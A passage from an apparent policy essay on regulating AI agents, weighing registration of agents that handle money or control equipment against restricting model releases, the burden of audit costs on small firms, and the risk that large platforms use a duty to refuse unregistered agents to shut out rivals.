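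Restricting what agents may connect to burdens people less than restricting which models may be released. A student could download any model and experiment with it without permission, and would need to register only if the agent were to handle money or control equipment. But this approach does not prevent harms that need no such connection, such as advice on making a weapon. If a model can give that advice, regulators must either restrict its release or accept the risk.

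The rules could also favour large firms. A $200,000 audit would cost a company with $1 million in annual revenue 20% of that revenue, but a company with $1 billion only 0.02%. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI rules shouldn't concentrate power in a few companies or put more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage. A regulator could pay for some of the tests, or exempt agents that can do little harm. It shouldn't exempt firms just because they are small, since a company with three employees can run an agent that moves millions of dollars.

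A duty to refuse unregistered agents could also harm competition, because a large shopping site could use it as an excuse to keep out its rivals' registered agents. The open interface in Senator Warner's draft would prevent this. Any duty to refuse unregistered agents should come with a duty to accept registered ones, and with an appeal for owners whose agents a platform turns away.
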